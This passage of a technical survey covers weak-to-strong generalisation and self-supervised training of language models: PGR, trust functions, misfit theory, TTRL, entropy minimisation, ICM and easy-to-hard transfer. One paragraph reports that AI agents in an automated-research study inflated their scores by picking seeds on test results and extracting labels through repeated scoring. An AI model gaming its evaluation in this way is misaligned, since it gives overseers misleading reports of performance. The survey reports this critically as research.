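The weight α rises from zero over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The cut-off for rounding shifts so that exactly half of each batch rounds to "yes", which prevents the student from confidently answering "yes" to everything. Setting the cut-off this way requires knowing roughly how common each answer is, and is practical only when there are few possible answers.

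Once α passes 0.5, the target is always on the same side of 0.5 as the student's own answer, whatever the teacher's label. The largest students reach this point about 13% of the way through training. From then on they learn mostly from their own answers, and the teacher's main contribution is having shown them early on what the task was.

With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the added term raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly lowered performance when teacher and student were close in size. One would expect this if the large model already had most of the ability, since a student can gain from relying on its own predictions only when they are usually right.

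### How much the student could already do

PGR starts from the teacher's score, so it can credit weak labels for abilities the student already had. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) instead measures recovery from the student's score before it trained on those labels. The difference can be large. In one experiment, a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that scored 43.1% on multiple-choice questions taught a 13-billion-parameter version. The PGR column here applies the original formula to the paper's scores.

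| Student | Accuracy | PGR | Recovery from the untrained score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 73.8% | 81% | 0% |
| Weak labels chosen at random | 74.7% | 83% | 12% |
| Weak labels chosen by a trust function | 80.9% | 99% | 96% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 100% | 100% |

A student that had never seen a label would already have a PGR of 81%. The problem was probably smaller in the 2023 experiments, because most of those models did poorly on the language datasets when simply prompted. But on many of the datasets, prompting the largest models with five correctly answered examples worked about as well as fine-tuning them, so their knowledge was fairly easy to bring out.

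A trust function is a small network that uses the teacher's activations at the last token to estimate whether the teacher's answer is right. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained one on a related dataset with correct labels, then trained the student on only the teacher's answers that it rated highest. On the multiple-choice questions, 98% of these answers were correct, so the student was hardly learning from weak labels. The method needs correct labels for a similar task, and it worked less well when the kind of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

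In mathematics the filter mattered much less. A Qwen teacher that solved 4.3% of the competition problems in the test supplied the labels for training an eight-billion-parameter Qwen student with GRPO. The student's score rose from 18.9% to 26.0% with a random selection of the teacher's labels, 26.6% with filtered labels and 27.4% with correct labels. These gains are weak evidence that the student learned much from the content of the labels, because Qwen models have improved at maths with much worse rewards.

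### AI agents search for better methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave the problem to AI agents. The teacher and student were Qwen models with half a billion and four billion parameters, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000.

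Each agent proposed ideas, ran its own experiments and shared its findings with the others. The agents made faster progress when the researchers gave each one a different starting direction. Otherwise, most soon settled on a few ideas such as self-training. The comparison with people is somewhat uneven, because the researchers tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones.

The post describes five of the agents' methods:

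| Method | What it does | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency probe with evolutionary search | Finds a direction in the student's activations that gives consistent answers, then refines the student for consistency | 0.93 |
| EM posterior | Estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong and corrects it using the student's own opinion | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's internal grouping of the data | 0.75 |
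| MDL curriculum | Trains on the teacher's most confident labels first, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Softens the labels that the student finds hardest to learn | 0.62 |

The first method shows that the teacher may need to supply very little. It presents each pair of replies in both orders and looks for a direction in the student's activations that picks the same reply each time. Finding this direction needs no labels, but doesn't determine which end means "better", so the method chooses the end that agrees with most of the teacher's labels. It then trains the student mainly on examples where the direction and the teacher agree. Finally, it makes small random changes to the student and moves it towards those that make its answers more confident and less dependent on the order of the replies.

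The EM posterior method combines the two models' predictions using Bayes' rule. Suppose the untrained student gives reply A an 80% probability of being better, and the teacher, which is right 70% of the time on examples like this one, labels B as better. The probability that A is better is then 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63%. The student trains on this probability instead of the teacher's label, and the method then repeats the calculation with the improved student.

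Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to maths and coding tasks in which the models had to judge whether a solution was correct. They retuned only the settings. The best-scoring method worked on both tasks. The other worked on maths but failed on code, because it relied on the untrained student's predictions, which were much worse for code. Wen and colleagues also tried the EM posterior method on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. The base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels, although the researchers had tried only one simple way of eliciting them.

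The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some trained with many random seeds, kept the model with the best test score and used it to train the next generation. Others changed one prediction at a time and watched the score to find each correct label. In maths they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. In coding they ran the programs, so they needed neither the teacher nor the student.

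The researchers used chat preferences for the main result because that task was the hardest to exploit. But picking seeds and extracting labels work on any yes-or-no test that can be scored an unlimited number of times, so 0.97 may be somewhat too high. The transfer to maths and code is better evidence that at least one method was sound. The null result on Sonnet 4.0 gives reason to doubt that such methods work on large models without further changes.

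### When failing to copy helps

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions a student trained to reproduce a weaker teacher's labels improves on them by at least the amount its outputs differ from them. They call this amount the misfit.

The idea is easiest to see with two inputs, because a model's predictions are then a point in a plane. Let the correct value be 1 for both inputs, so the truth is (1, 1). The teacher predicts 5 for the first input and 1 for the second, so its squared error is 4² + 0² = 16. Suppose the student's representation is the same for both inputs, so it can only give them equal values. The closest it can get to the teacher's (5, 1) is (3, 3). Its squared error is 2² + 2² = 8, half the teacher's, and its squared disagreement with the teacher is also 8.

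In general, let V be the set of predictions that the student can produce, t the truth, w the teacher and s the point in V closest to w. V must contain t, and it must be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Then

‖s − t‖² ≤ ‖w − t‖² − ‖s − w‖²

To derive this, move from s a fraction λ of the way towards t. The new point, s + λ(t − s), is in V because V is convex, so it can't be closer to w than s is:

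‖w − s − λ(t − s)‖² ≥ ‖w − s‖²

Expanding the left side and cancelling leaves λ²‖t − s‖² − 2λ(w − s)·(t − s) ≥ 0. If we divide by λ and let it shrink to zero, we get (w − s)·(t − s) ≤ 0. Geometrically, the angle at s between the teacher and the truth is at least a right angle. The teacher's squared error is

‖w − t‖² = ‖w − s‖² + ‖s − t‖² − 2(w − s)·(t − s)

and the last term, with its minus sign, is never negative. Leaving it out gives the inequality.

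In the example, V is a whole line, so the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the two sides of the inequality are equal, as in Pythagoras's theorem. If the student could only produce equal values between 0 and 2, it would stop at (2, 2). Its error would be 2 and its disagreement with the teacher would be 3² + 1² = 10, so the inequality would guarantee only that the error is at most 16 − 10 = 6.

The same picture shows when a student inherits a mistake. A teacher at (5, 5) is wrong about both inputs in the same way. The student can copy it exactly, so the disagreement is zero and both have an error of 32.

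Charikar and colleagues tested the result by training linear output layers on frozen representations. On synthetic data, the gain almost exactly equalled the misfit. The match was worse on real data. When the models predicted a chemical property of molecules, the student's error was larger than the teacher's error minus the misfit for all eight teachers, for example 1.07 compared with 0.90. A second version of the theorem allows for this by adding error terms for limited data and for a true function slightly outside V. The teacher with the lowest value of error minus misfit still produced the best student.

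They also swapped the roles, so that the weaker model learned from the stronger one. The misfit, which is how much the student disagrees with its teacher, then measured how much accuracy the student lost. Disagreeing with a teacher helps only if the student is able to learn the correct answers.

The assumption most likely to fail for language models is convexity. It holds for a linear layer on frozen features, but fine-tuning usually changes the whole network, and one network generally can't produce the average of the predictions of two networks of the same size. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with cross-entropy. It also weakens the convexity assumption by combining k student models, with an extra error term that vanishes as k grows, but an ordinary student is a single model.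 Even without the convexity problem, a large network with all its parameters free to change could probably fit its teacher's labels almost perfectly, which would make the guaranteed gain close to zero. The inequality doesn't explain why a large language model would fail to copy its teacher in this way.

### Correctly labelled neighbours

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, offer one reason a student can correct its teacher's mistakes. Suppose the teacher mislabels one film review but correctly labels nine close paraphrases of it. A student that gives all ten the same label must disagree with the teacher either once or nine times. Disagreeing once gives a lower training loss, so training favours the correct label.

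Their expansion condition makes this precise. Within one class, such as positive reviews, let B be the examples that the teacher labels correctly and A those it gets wrong. For every sufficiently large subset U of B that the student's behaviour could pick out, the neighbours N(U) must satisfy

P(N(U) | A) > c · P(U | B)

With c = 0.8, for example, any half of the correctly labelled reviews must have neighbours among more than 40% of the mislabelled ones. If the student answers consistently across neighbours and fits the teacher's labels reasonably well, its true error is at most

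(its disagreement with the teacher) + α(1 − 3c/2)

where α is the teacher's error rate for that class. When c is above 2/3, the second term is negative, and the student can have a lower error rate than its teacher.

Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews with a very crude teacher. It called a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained text representation. These are the worst results from five training runs on the reviews that the teacher labelled, with the bound calculated from the formula above:

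| True class | Measured c | Teacher's error | Disagreement | Bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 12% | 9% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones, a difference that overall accuracy would not show. The teacher gave no labels for reviews that contained neither word, but the student still did well on them, with error rates of 16% and 29%. A student that only counted words could have copied the teacher's rule exactly without learning anything else.

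The theory assumes that the student is consistent across neighbours, at least on average, and language models may not be. The spurious-reward experiments showed that rewording a question or changing the prompt can change a model's method and its score. The theory also assumes that the examples the teacher mislabels have correctly labelled neighbours. If the teacher is wrong about an entire topic, those neighbours have wrong labels too, and a consistent student will learn the error more thoroughly.

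### What pretraining contributes

Neither of these theories explains where the student's useful representation comes from. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats pretraining as a warm start that places the student close enough to the truth for flawed labels to guide it the rest of the way.

In their mathematical model, the correct answer depends on one direction v* in a space with very many dimensions. A randomly initialised student can't find this direction from a limited amount of data, even with correct labels. Pretraining gives it a starting direction w near v*. There, the gradient of the loss on the teacher's labels satisfies

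∇L(w) · (w − v*) ≥ μ‖w − v*‖² − φ‖w − v*‖

where μ describes how strongly correct labels would pull the student towards v*, and φ limits how far the teacher's bias can distort the gradient. The right side is positive as long as the distance from the truth is greater than φ/μ, so up to that point training moves the student closer on average. Beyond it, the teacher's bias can cancel the pull. A biased teacher therefore limits how close the student is sure to get, however much the student knew at the start.

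They tested the idea on students trained from 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two openly documented language models, using labels from one-billion-parameter teachers. The task was to predict which replies people or AI judges had found more helpful or harmless. Students beat their teachers only when trained from later checkpoints, and their scores then levelled off and fluctuated.

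This supports the claim that pretraining matters, but the test isn't very demanding, because a large model that has barely started training isn't yet a strong student. Yao and colleagues also found that a checkpoint did better on weak labels if a linear classifier could predict the correct answer from its activations. This finding is less informative than it sounds, because their students were also linear classifiers on frozen activations, trained on worse labels.

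The theory's doubtful assumption is that pretraining works like principal component analysis, a method that finds the direction in which the data vary most, and that this direction is closely related to the task. For three common activation functions, the guarantee applies only if the student starts within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the true direction, depending on the function, although in simulations a start up to about 50 degrees away could work. A language model learns many things at once in pretraining, and nothing ensures that the one a supervisor cares about is as prominent as the theory requires.

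*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) makes the less specific assumption that the student has learned many tasks, each depending on one direction within its own small subspace. It has learned the subspaces but not the exact directions. A teacher that specialises in one task then supplies the labels, and the student finds the direction after about s^(3/2) examples, where s is the dimension of the subspace. With 100 dimensions, that is on the order of 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. A learner searching a full space of 10,000 dimensions would need on the order of 10,000. The student can also keep its features for the other tasks if those tasks have enough of its neurons.

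Some evidence suggests that real models change in a similar way. Burns and colleagues trained a linear classifier with correct labels on a base model's activations, and it averaged 72% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 78% when they fine-tuned the model on weak labels before training the classifier. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. So fine-tuning on weak labels had made the right answer easier to read from the model's activations.

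Awano and Suzuki's theorem guarantees the student no better accuracy than its teacher in finding the direction, so it doesn't show that the student surpasses the teacher at the task. The student does gain efficiency and keep its other abilities. The theorem also assumes that the student already has separate groups of neurons for each task and trains almost entirely on inputs from the right subspace. A language model may mix its tasks much more, and the experiments used only synthetic data.

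### Students no stronger than their teachers

A student can outperform its teacher even without being stronger. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a teacher and a student that are both linear regressions with the same p parameters and the same training rule. The teacher learns from noisy data. The student learns from m new inputs labelled by the teacher, and among all the solutions that fit these labels perfectly, it takes the one with the smallest parameters.

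If m is at least p, the labels determine every parameter, and the student is an exact copy of the teacher. With fewer labels, the student keeps only the part of the teacher's solution that lies in an m-dimensional subspace. On average, it keeps more of the solution in the directions in which the inputs vary most. If the teacher's solution is mostly right in those directions and mostly noise in the others, the student loses more noise than signal.

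A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Let the true coefficient in some direction be 1, and the teacher's be 1 plus an error that averages zero. If the student keeps a fraction ℓ of the teacher's coefficient, its expected squared error is (1 − ℓ)² + ℓ²e², where e² is the teacher's expected squared error. If e² is 9, keeping 20% of the coefficient lowers the expected squared error from 9 to 1. If e² is 0.1, keeping 20% raises it from 0.1 to 0.644.

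Whether the student improves overall depends on how unevenly the inputs vary. If they vary equally in all directions, the student loses signal and noise in the same proportion and can't improve. Zeinalpour and Najafi analyse inputs whose variance in the i-th direction is i^(−a). For a between 1 and 2, the student beats a noisy teacher at any fixed ratio m/p below one, provided m and p are large. For a between 2 and about 2.41, it does so only if m/p is large enough. In a second model, where the student does have more features than its teacher, either the number of labels or the number of features can be the bottleneck.

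So part of an observed weak-to-strong gain may be due to limited data rather than the student's own knowledge. This fits the finding that students got worse when trained for too long. Zeinalpour and Najafi also cite a study of language model distillation in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage.

The result is hard to apply to language models, mainly because it assumes a student that starts with no knowledge and fits every label exactly. A pretrained model has strong tendencies before fine-tuning, and developers usually stop training long before it has memorised all the labels. Language models also have far more parameters than fine-tuning examples, so we can't locate their bottleneck by comparing m with p.

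### Which mistakes students inherit

Burns and colleagues tested whether the kind of mistake in the labels affects how much the student improves on them. The student barely improved on a teacher that used only some of the student's own internal features, whose answers it could reproduce exactly. They also made labels with the same accuracy by flipping correct ones at random. The student became much more accurate than these labels, since random mistakes have no pattern to learn. When the wrong labels were on the longest examples, the student learned this pattern quickly.

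Mistakes by real weak models were in between. Large students copied fewer of them than small students did, despite having more capacity to copy them. This may be because a large model detects little pattern in a small model's mistakes.

To test what happens when copying is easy, the researchers added a sentence to every question, stating the teacher's answer and asking for the student's own. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The student's knowledge and the labels were unchanged, but copying had become the simplest way to fit the labels.

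Small models may be an imperfect analogy for human supervisors, because a strong model may find a person's mistakes easier to copy than a small model's. Language models learn from human writing, so they have had a lot of practice at predicting what people will say, including when people are wrong. Burns and colleagues consider this one of two main reasons why their results may be too optimistic. The other is that the pretraining data probably contained human answers to many of the test tasks, at least indirectly, whereas no such answers would exist for tasks that people can't do.

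## Training on the model's own agreement or on easy questions only

The confidence term that Burns and colleagues added to weak-to-strong training made large students learn mostly from their own answers. Several later methods drop the teacher and train a model only on its own outputs. These methods rely on the model's correct answers agreeing with one another more often than its wrong ones do. A related approach, easy-to-hard generalisation, uses correct labels, but only for questions that people can check.

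### Majority voting as a reward

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, replaced the stored answer in RLVR with a vote. The model writes 64 rollouts for each question, and the most common final answer becomes the label. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of these rollouts, with a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise. The model votes again each time a question comes up, so the labels can improve as the model improves. The name, short for test-time reinforcement learning, refers to training on the test questions without their answers.

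| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

Unlike coin-flip rewards, voting clearly helped several model families. The size of the gains is less certain, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score on MATH-500 is one of the disputed baselines. Some of the improvement came from learning to end answers sooner. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each difficulty level of MATH-500 separately, its score rose from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest problems and from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest. Before training, it did worse on the easiest problems than on those of medium difficulty (36.3%),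 so something other than mathematical ability was probably limiting its score. With a limit of 3,072 tokens, its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens before training and 624 after.

### When the vote is right

Suppose a question has two plausible answers, and each independent rollout is correct 60% of the time. A majority vote then gives a much better label than a single rollout. The vote is correct 68% of the time with 5 rollouts, 79% with 15, and about 95% with 65.

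But this works only if the 60% applies to each question. A model could instead get six questions in ten right every time and give the same wrong answer to each of the other four every time. Its average accuracy and the accuracy of its votes would then both be 60%, however many rollouts it wrote. Extra rollouts give a better estimate of the answer the model tends to give, which doesn't help if that answer is wrong.

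A majority vote over the model's own answers is a useful training signal only where the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one. When there are many possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half of the rollouts. If 30% of rollouts are correct and no wrong answer gets more than 10%, the vote will usually be right. If one wrong answer gets 50%, GRPO gives the rollouts with that answer an advantage of +1 and all the others, including the correct ones, −1. Rad and colleagues' measure J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, is 1 when the vote is correct and negative when it is wrong.

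Zuo and colleagues offer a more optimistic explanation. On AIME 2024, the first votes of Qwen2.5-Math-7B were right for only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards matched those a correct verifier would have given. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them didn't match the label even when the label was wrong, so they correctly received no reward, which the paper calls a "lucky hit".

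The 92% reward accuracy is weak evidence that the rewards were useful. The model's accuracy was about 13%, so giving no rollout a reward would have been right about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. Suppose 10% of rollouts are correct, 17% share one wrong answer and 73% are spread across other wrong answers. The vote picks the shared wrong answer as the label, and 73% of the rewards are correct because the spread-out wrong answers get none. But the rollouts that match the label get an advantage of about +2.2 and the correct ones get about −0.45, so the update favours the wrong answer.

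On AIME, the final score of 40.2% is close to the 37% of problems on which the initial majority vote was correct. Most of the gain could have come from the model learning to give its existing consensus answer every time. That can't explain all of the gain on AMC problems, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended more than 20 points above its initial majority-vote score. Learning from some questions probably improved its votes on others.

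### When a wrong answer takes over

Because the model's own answers determine the rewards, training can reinforce a mistake. Suppose the model initially gives the correct answer 35% of the time, one wrong answer 40% of the time and other answers 25% of the time, and each round of training multiplies the odds of the most common answer by 1.5. After five rounds, the model gives the wrong answer 84% of the time and the correct one just under 10%. After ten rounds, the figures are about 97% and 1.5%. Once every rollout agrees, training on that question stops, so the model can recover only through training on other questions.

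*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle, in which rewarding a popular false answer increases its share of the vote, and proposes checking answers with external tools before counting the votes. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that voting also discards information, since a narrow win gives the same label as a unanimous one.

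*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the period in which the correct answer loses its majority and the reward stops being reliable. Its method tracks two quantities for each problem, without using correct answers. The match rate is the share of rollouts that agree with the winning answer, and the flip rate is how often the winning answer has changed in recent steps. They can be used to detect an unstable vote early enough to intervene. They are much less useful once the vote has settled on a wrong answer, because the match rate is then high and the flip rate low, just as when it settles on a correct one.

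### Lowering entropy directly

Voting requires final answers that a program can compare, which rules out most code and prose. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, instead trained models to be more certain of each token. The entropy of the next-token distribution is

H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

where pⱼ is the probability of token j. In one version, the model writes an answer and the optimiser directly lowers the sum of H over its tokens. In another, the negative of that sum is the reward in reinforcement learning.

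With only two options, let p be the probability of the first and z its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The slope of the entropy is then

dH/dz = −z · p(1 − p)

Lowering H raises z if z is positive and lowers z if z is negative, so the more likely option becomes even more likely, whether or not it is correct. Like majority voting, the method therefore relies on the model's preferred option usually being correct, but it relies on this for each token.

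For mathematics the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 problems, and for programming a different seven-billion-parameter model on 25,000.

| Training | Average on five maths tests | Average on two coding tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 22.3% |
| Correct rewards, GRPO | 42.1% | 25.4% |
| Correct rewards, RLoo | 43.9% | 27.5% |
| Reward for agreeing with other rollouts | 40.7% | Not applicable |
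| Lowering entropy directly | 40.2% | 22.8% |
| Reward for low entropy | 42.9% | 27.0% |

The reinforcement learning runs did use some supervision, because Agarwal and colleagues used a validation set to decide when to stop. How well the method worked also depended heavily on the model. Correct rewards raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 40.6% to 52.0% on MATH-500, but no version of entropy training took it above 42.2%. Across the five maths tests, entropy training raised Llama's average from 19.6% to at most 20.5%, while lowering the sampling temperature, which leaves the parameters unchanged, raised it to 23.1%. On a task of predicting a person's values from their earlier statements, entropy training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 65.9% to at most 66.3%. The model's confidence is a poor guide on this task, because its assumptions about people in general may be wrong about a particular person.

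Contamination doesn't seem to be necessary for a gain. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* pretrained a seven-billion-parameter model from scratch on data strictly filtered to remove test material. About ten steps of entropy minimisation on a single unlabelled example still improved its mathematics, logic and coding.

### Labels that predict one another

Voting and entropy minimisation treat each question separately. Internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, looks for agreement across questions. It searches for a set of labels D with a high score

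U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

The sum measures how well a pretrained model predicts each label yᵢ when its prompt contains the other examples and their labels. I(D) counts pairs of labels that contradict each other, and α sets the balance between the sum and I(D).

One of the paper's examples has four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, and the same two claims about cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Only one claim in each pair can be true, so there are four consistent ways to label them. The model can best predict the labels when honesty and correct code are both labelled as more harmless, because a single concept then explains all four labels.

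Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to about eight examples.
2. It picks another example, which may already have a label, and gives it the label that the model finds most likely given the rest.
3. It repairs any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if U rises by Δ > 0. Otherwise it keeps it with probability e^(Δ/T), where the "temperature" T falls over time.

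The last step lets the search escape from a poor early set. A change that lowers U by 2 has an 82% chance of being kept at T = 10 but 14% at T = 1. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama models on the labels that ICM had found:

| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
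| Is this answer true? (questions about common misconceptions) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The reference labels were correct except in the third task, where each came from a single human annotator. People were right only about 60% of the time on the fourth task, so ICM revealed an ability that human labels would not have revealed. Randomly corrupted labels with the same accuracy as ICM's worked much worse, so tolerance of bad labels doesn't explain the results. Wen and colleagues couldn't rule out contamination for the Llama models, because Meta has not released their pretraining data.

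They also used a version of ICM to train a reward model from Claude 4 Sonnet's base model, then used that reward model to train a chatbot. On average, the chatbot scored about the same as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety but lower scores on maths and code. Another Anthropic reward model produced the scores, so they measure agreement with that model's preferences, not with users' opinions.

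ICM can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. The researchers made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this limit. It treats coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours and proves that self-improvement works when the pretrained model already approximates the process that generates the data well.

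### One training example

A model can also improve with almost no labels. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on copies of a single problem about wind pressure on a sail. Together with a second problem, which they tested separately, it gave these results:

| Training set | MATH-500 | Average of six maths tests |
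|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| One geometry problem | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| The sail problem and the geometry problem | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| 1,209 problems, including both | 73.6% | 35.9% |

The researchers chose the best checkpoint by its test scores, which inflates all the trained results somewhat. The sail problem can't have taught the model much mathematics. The untrained model usually got as far as the last step, the cube root of 2048, and 57.8% of its answers were 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place, whereas the stored answer was 12.8.

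Changing that stored answer separates the effect of the label from the effect of training in general. These are the best scores on MATH-500 in each condition:

| Stored answer | Best score |
|---|---|
| 12.7 (correct) | 73.4% |
| 12.8 (slightly wrong) | 74.8% |
| 4 (wrong, but the model sometimes gives it) | 57.0% |
| A large number that the model never gives | 64.4% |
| No reward, only a bonus for varied output | 63.4% |

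The impossible answer never earns a reward, so the only thing that had much effect in that run was a standard part of the researchers' training software, a bonus for varied output, which raises entropy. Agarwal and colleagues improved a Qwen maths model by lowering entropy, and Wang and colleagues improved one by raising it, so neither direction can be what makes a model reason well. More likely, the models started in such a poor state that many kinds of change helped, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gain to better formatting. A correct or nearly correct label added about ten points to this gain, while the wrong answer that the model could learn reduced it.

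Training accuracy on the single problem reached nearly 100% within 100 steps, but test scores kept rising for more than 1,000 steps. The bonus for varied output probably helps by causing occasional mistakes, so that some answers still get a lower reward than others. Without the bonus, improvement largely stopped after about 150 steps. Late in training, the model's solutions to the sail problem turned into multilingual gibberish mixed with the correct calculation, while its answers to test questions remained readable and accurate. The gain in test scores was much smaller outside the Qwen maths models. Training on the sail problem raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average score from 17.5% to 19.0%, and training on the full set instead raised it to 19.8%.

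### Labels for easy questions only

People can often label school-level questions reliably even when they can't label research-level ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested whether easy labels are enough. Their measure, the supervision gap recovered, is like PGR but uses scores on hard questions and starts from the untrained model:

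SGR = (trained on easy data − untrained) / (trained on hard data − untrained)

Across four sets of questions, including science, trivia and mathematics, training on easy questions usually produced 70% to 100% of the improvement on hard questions that training on hard questions did (the "supervision gap recovered", or SGR). Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, including knowledge needed for hard questions. They also found signs that the effect weakens when the test questions are much harder than the training questions.

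Other researchers found less transfer. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter maths model on easy problems, hard problems or both. Training on both worked best overall, and the model had trouble generalising from easy problems to hard ones and from hard to easy. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured difficulty by the results of thousands of language models instead of by human judgement. In their statistical model, a language model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))). They sorted each of six datasets into ten levels, fine-tuned models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. The models improved mostly on neighbouring levels, and on more distant levels they sometimes did worse than before fine-tuning.

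The two results are compatible. The SGR can be high even when training helps very little, as long as easy and hard data help about equally, whereas Kordi and colleagues measured the improvement itself. They also trained every parameter for five epochs on small sets (about 76 examples per level in the smallest dataset), which could easily damage a model already trained to follow instructions. Hase and colleagues used gentler methods, such as putting ten examples in the prompt.

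Most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, had little or no correlation with how hard the questions were for language models, so many questions that are "hard" by grade level may be easy for a model. Human difficulty is the relevant kind for supervision because it determines which questions people can label. But success on questions that are hard only for people doesn't show that labels for easy questions would help with questions that are hard for the model too.

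### The 2026 stress test

Most tests of these methods use tidy datasets in which truth is the most obvious thing to look for. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a project with Anthropic, introduces datasets without that advantage and tests ways of getting Llama 3.1 models to judge whether statements are true. Some methods used prompts, including one that repeatedly fed the model's own labels back to it as a substitute for ICM that needs less compute. Others used probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations. The easy-to-hard method trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger.

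Their first challenge was data with a feature more prominent than truth. When a maths prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The effect was stronger with real political statements. When the task was to identify factually correct statements, nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. With online comments, most methods detected toxicity at least about as well as sexual explicitness, even when prompted to detect sexual explicitness.

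The second challenge was unbalanced training data, which is normal when the aim is to detect rare failures. The researchers measured how well each method ranked safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method trained on them scored above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which didn't use these examples, reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one. Imbalance did not always hurt performance on maths solutions. Two kinds of unsupervised probe worked as well or better when every training example was wrong, but much worse when every example was right.

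For the third challenge, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political value judgements that have no correct answer. A good method would give the maths solutions very high or very low scores and the value judgements middling ones, so nearly all the variation in scores would come from the maths. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, but the maths accounted for less than 60% of the variation in every method's scores. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a post the researchers published in March 2026, adds that the method that fed back its own labels ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

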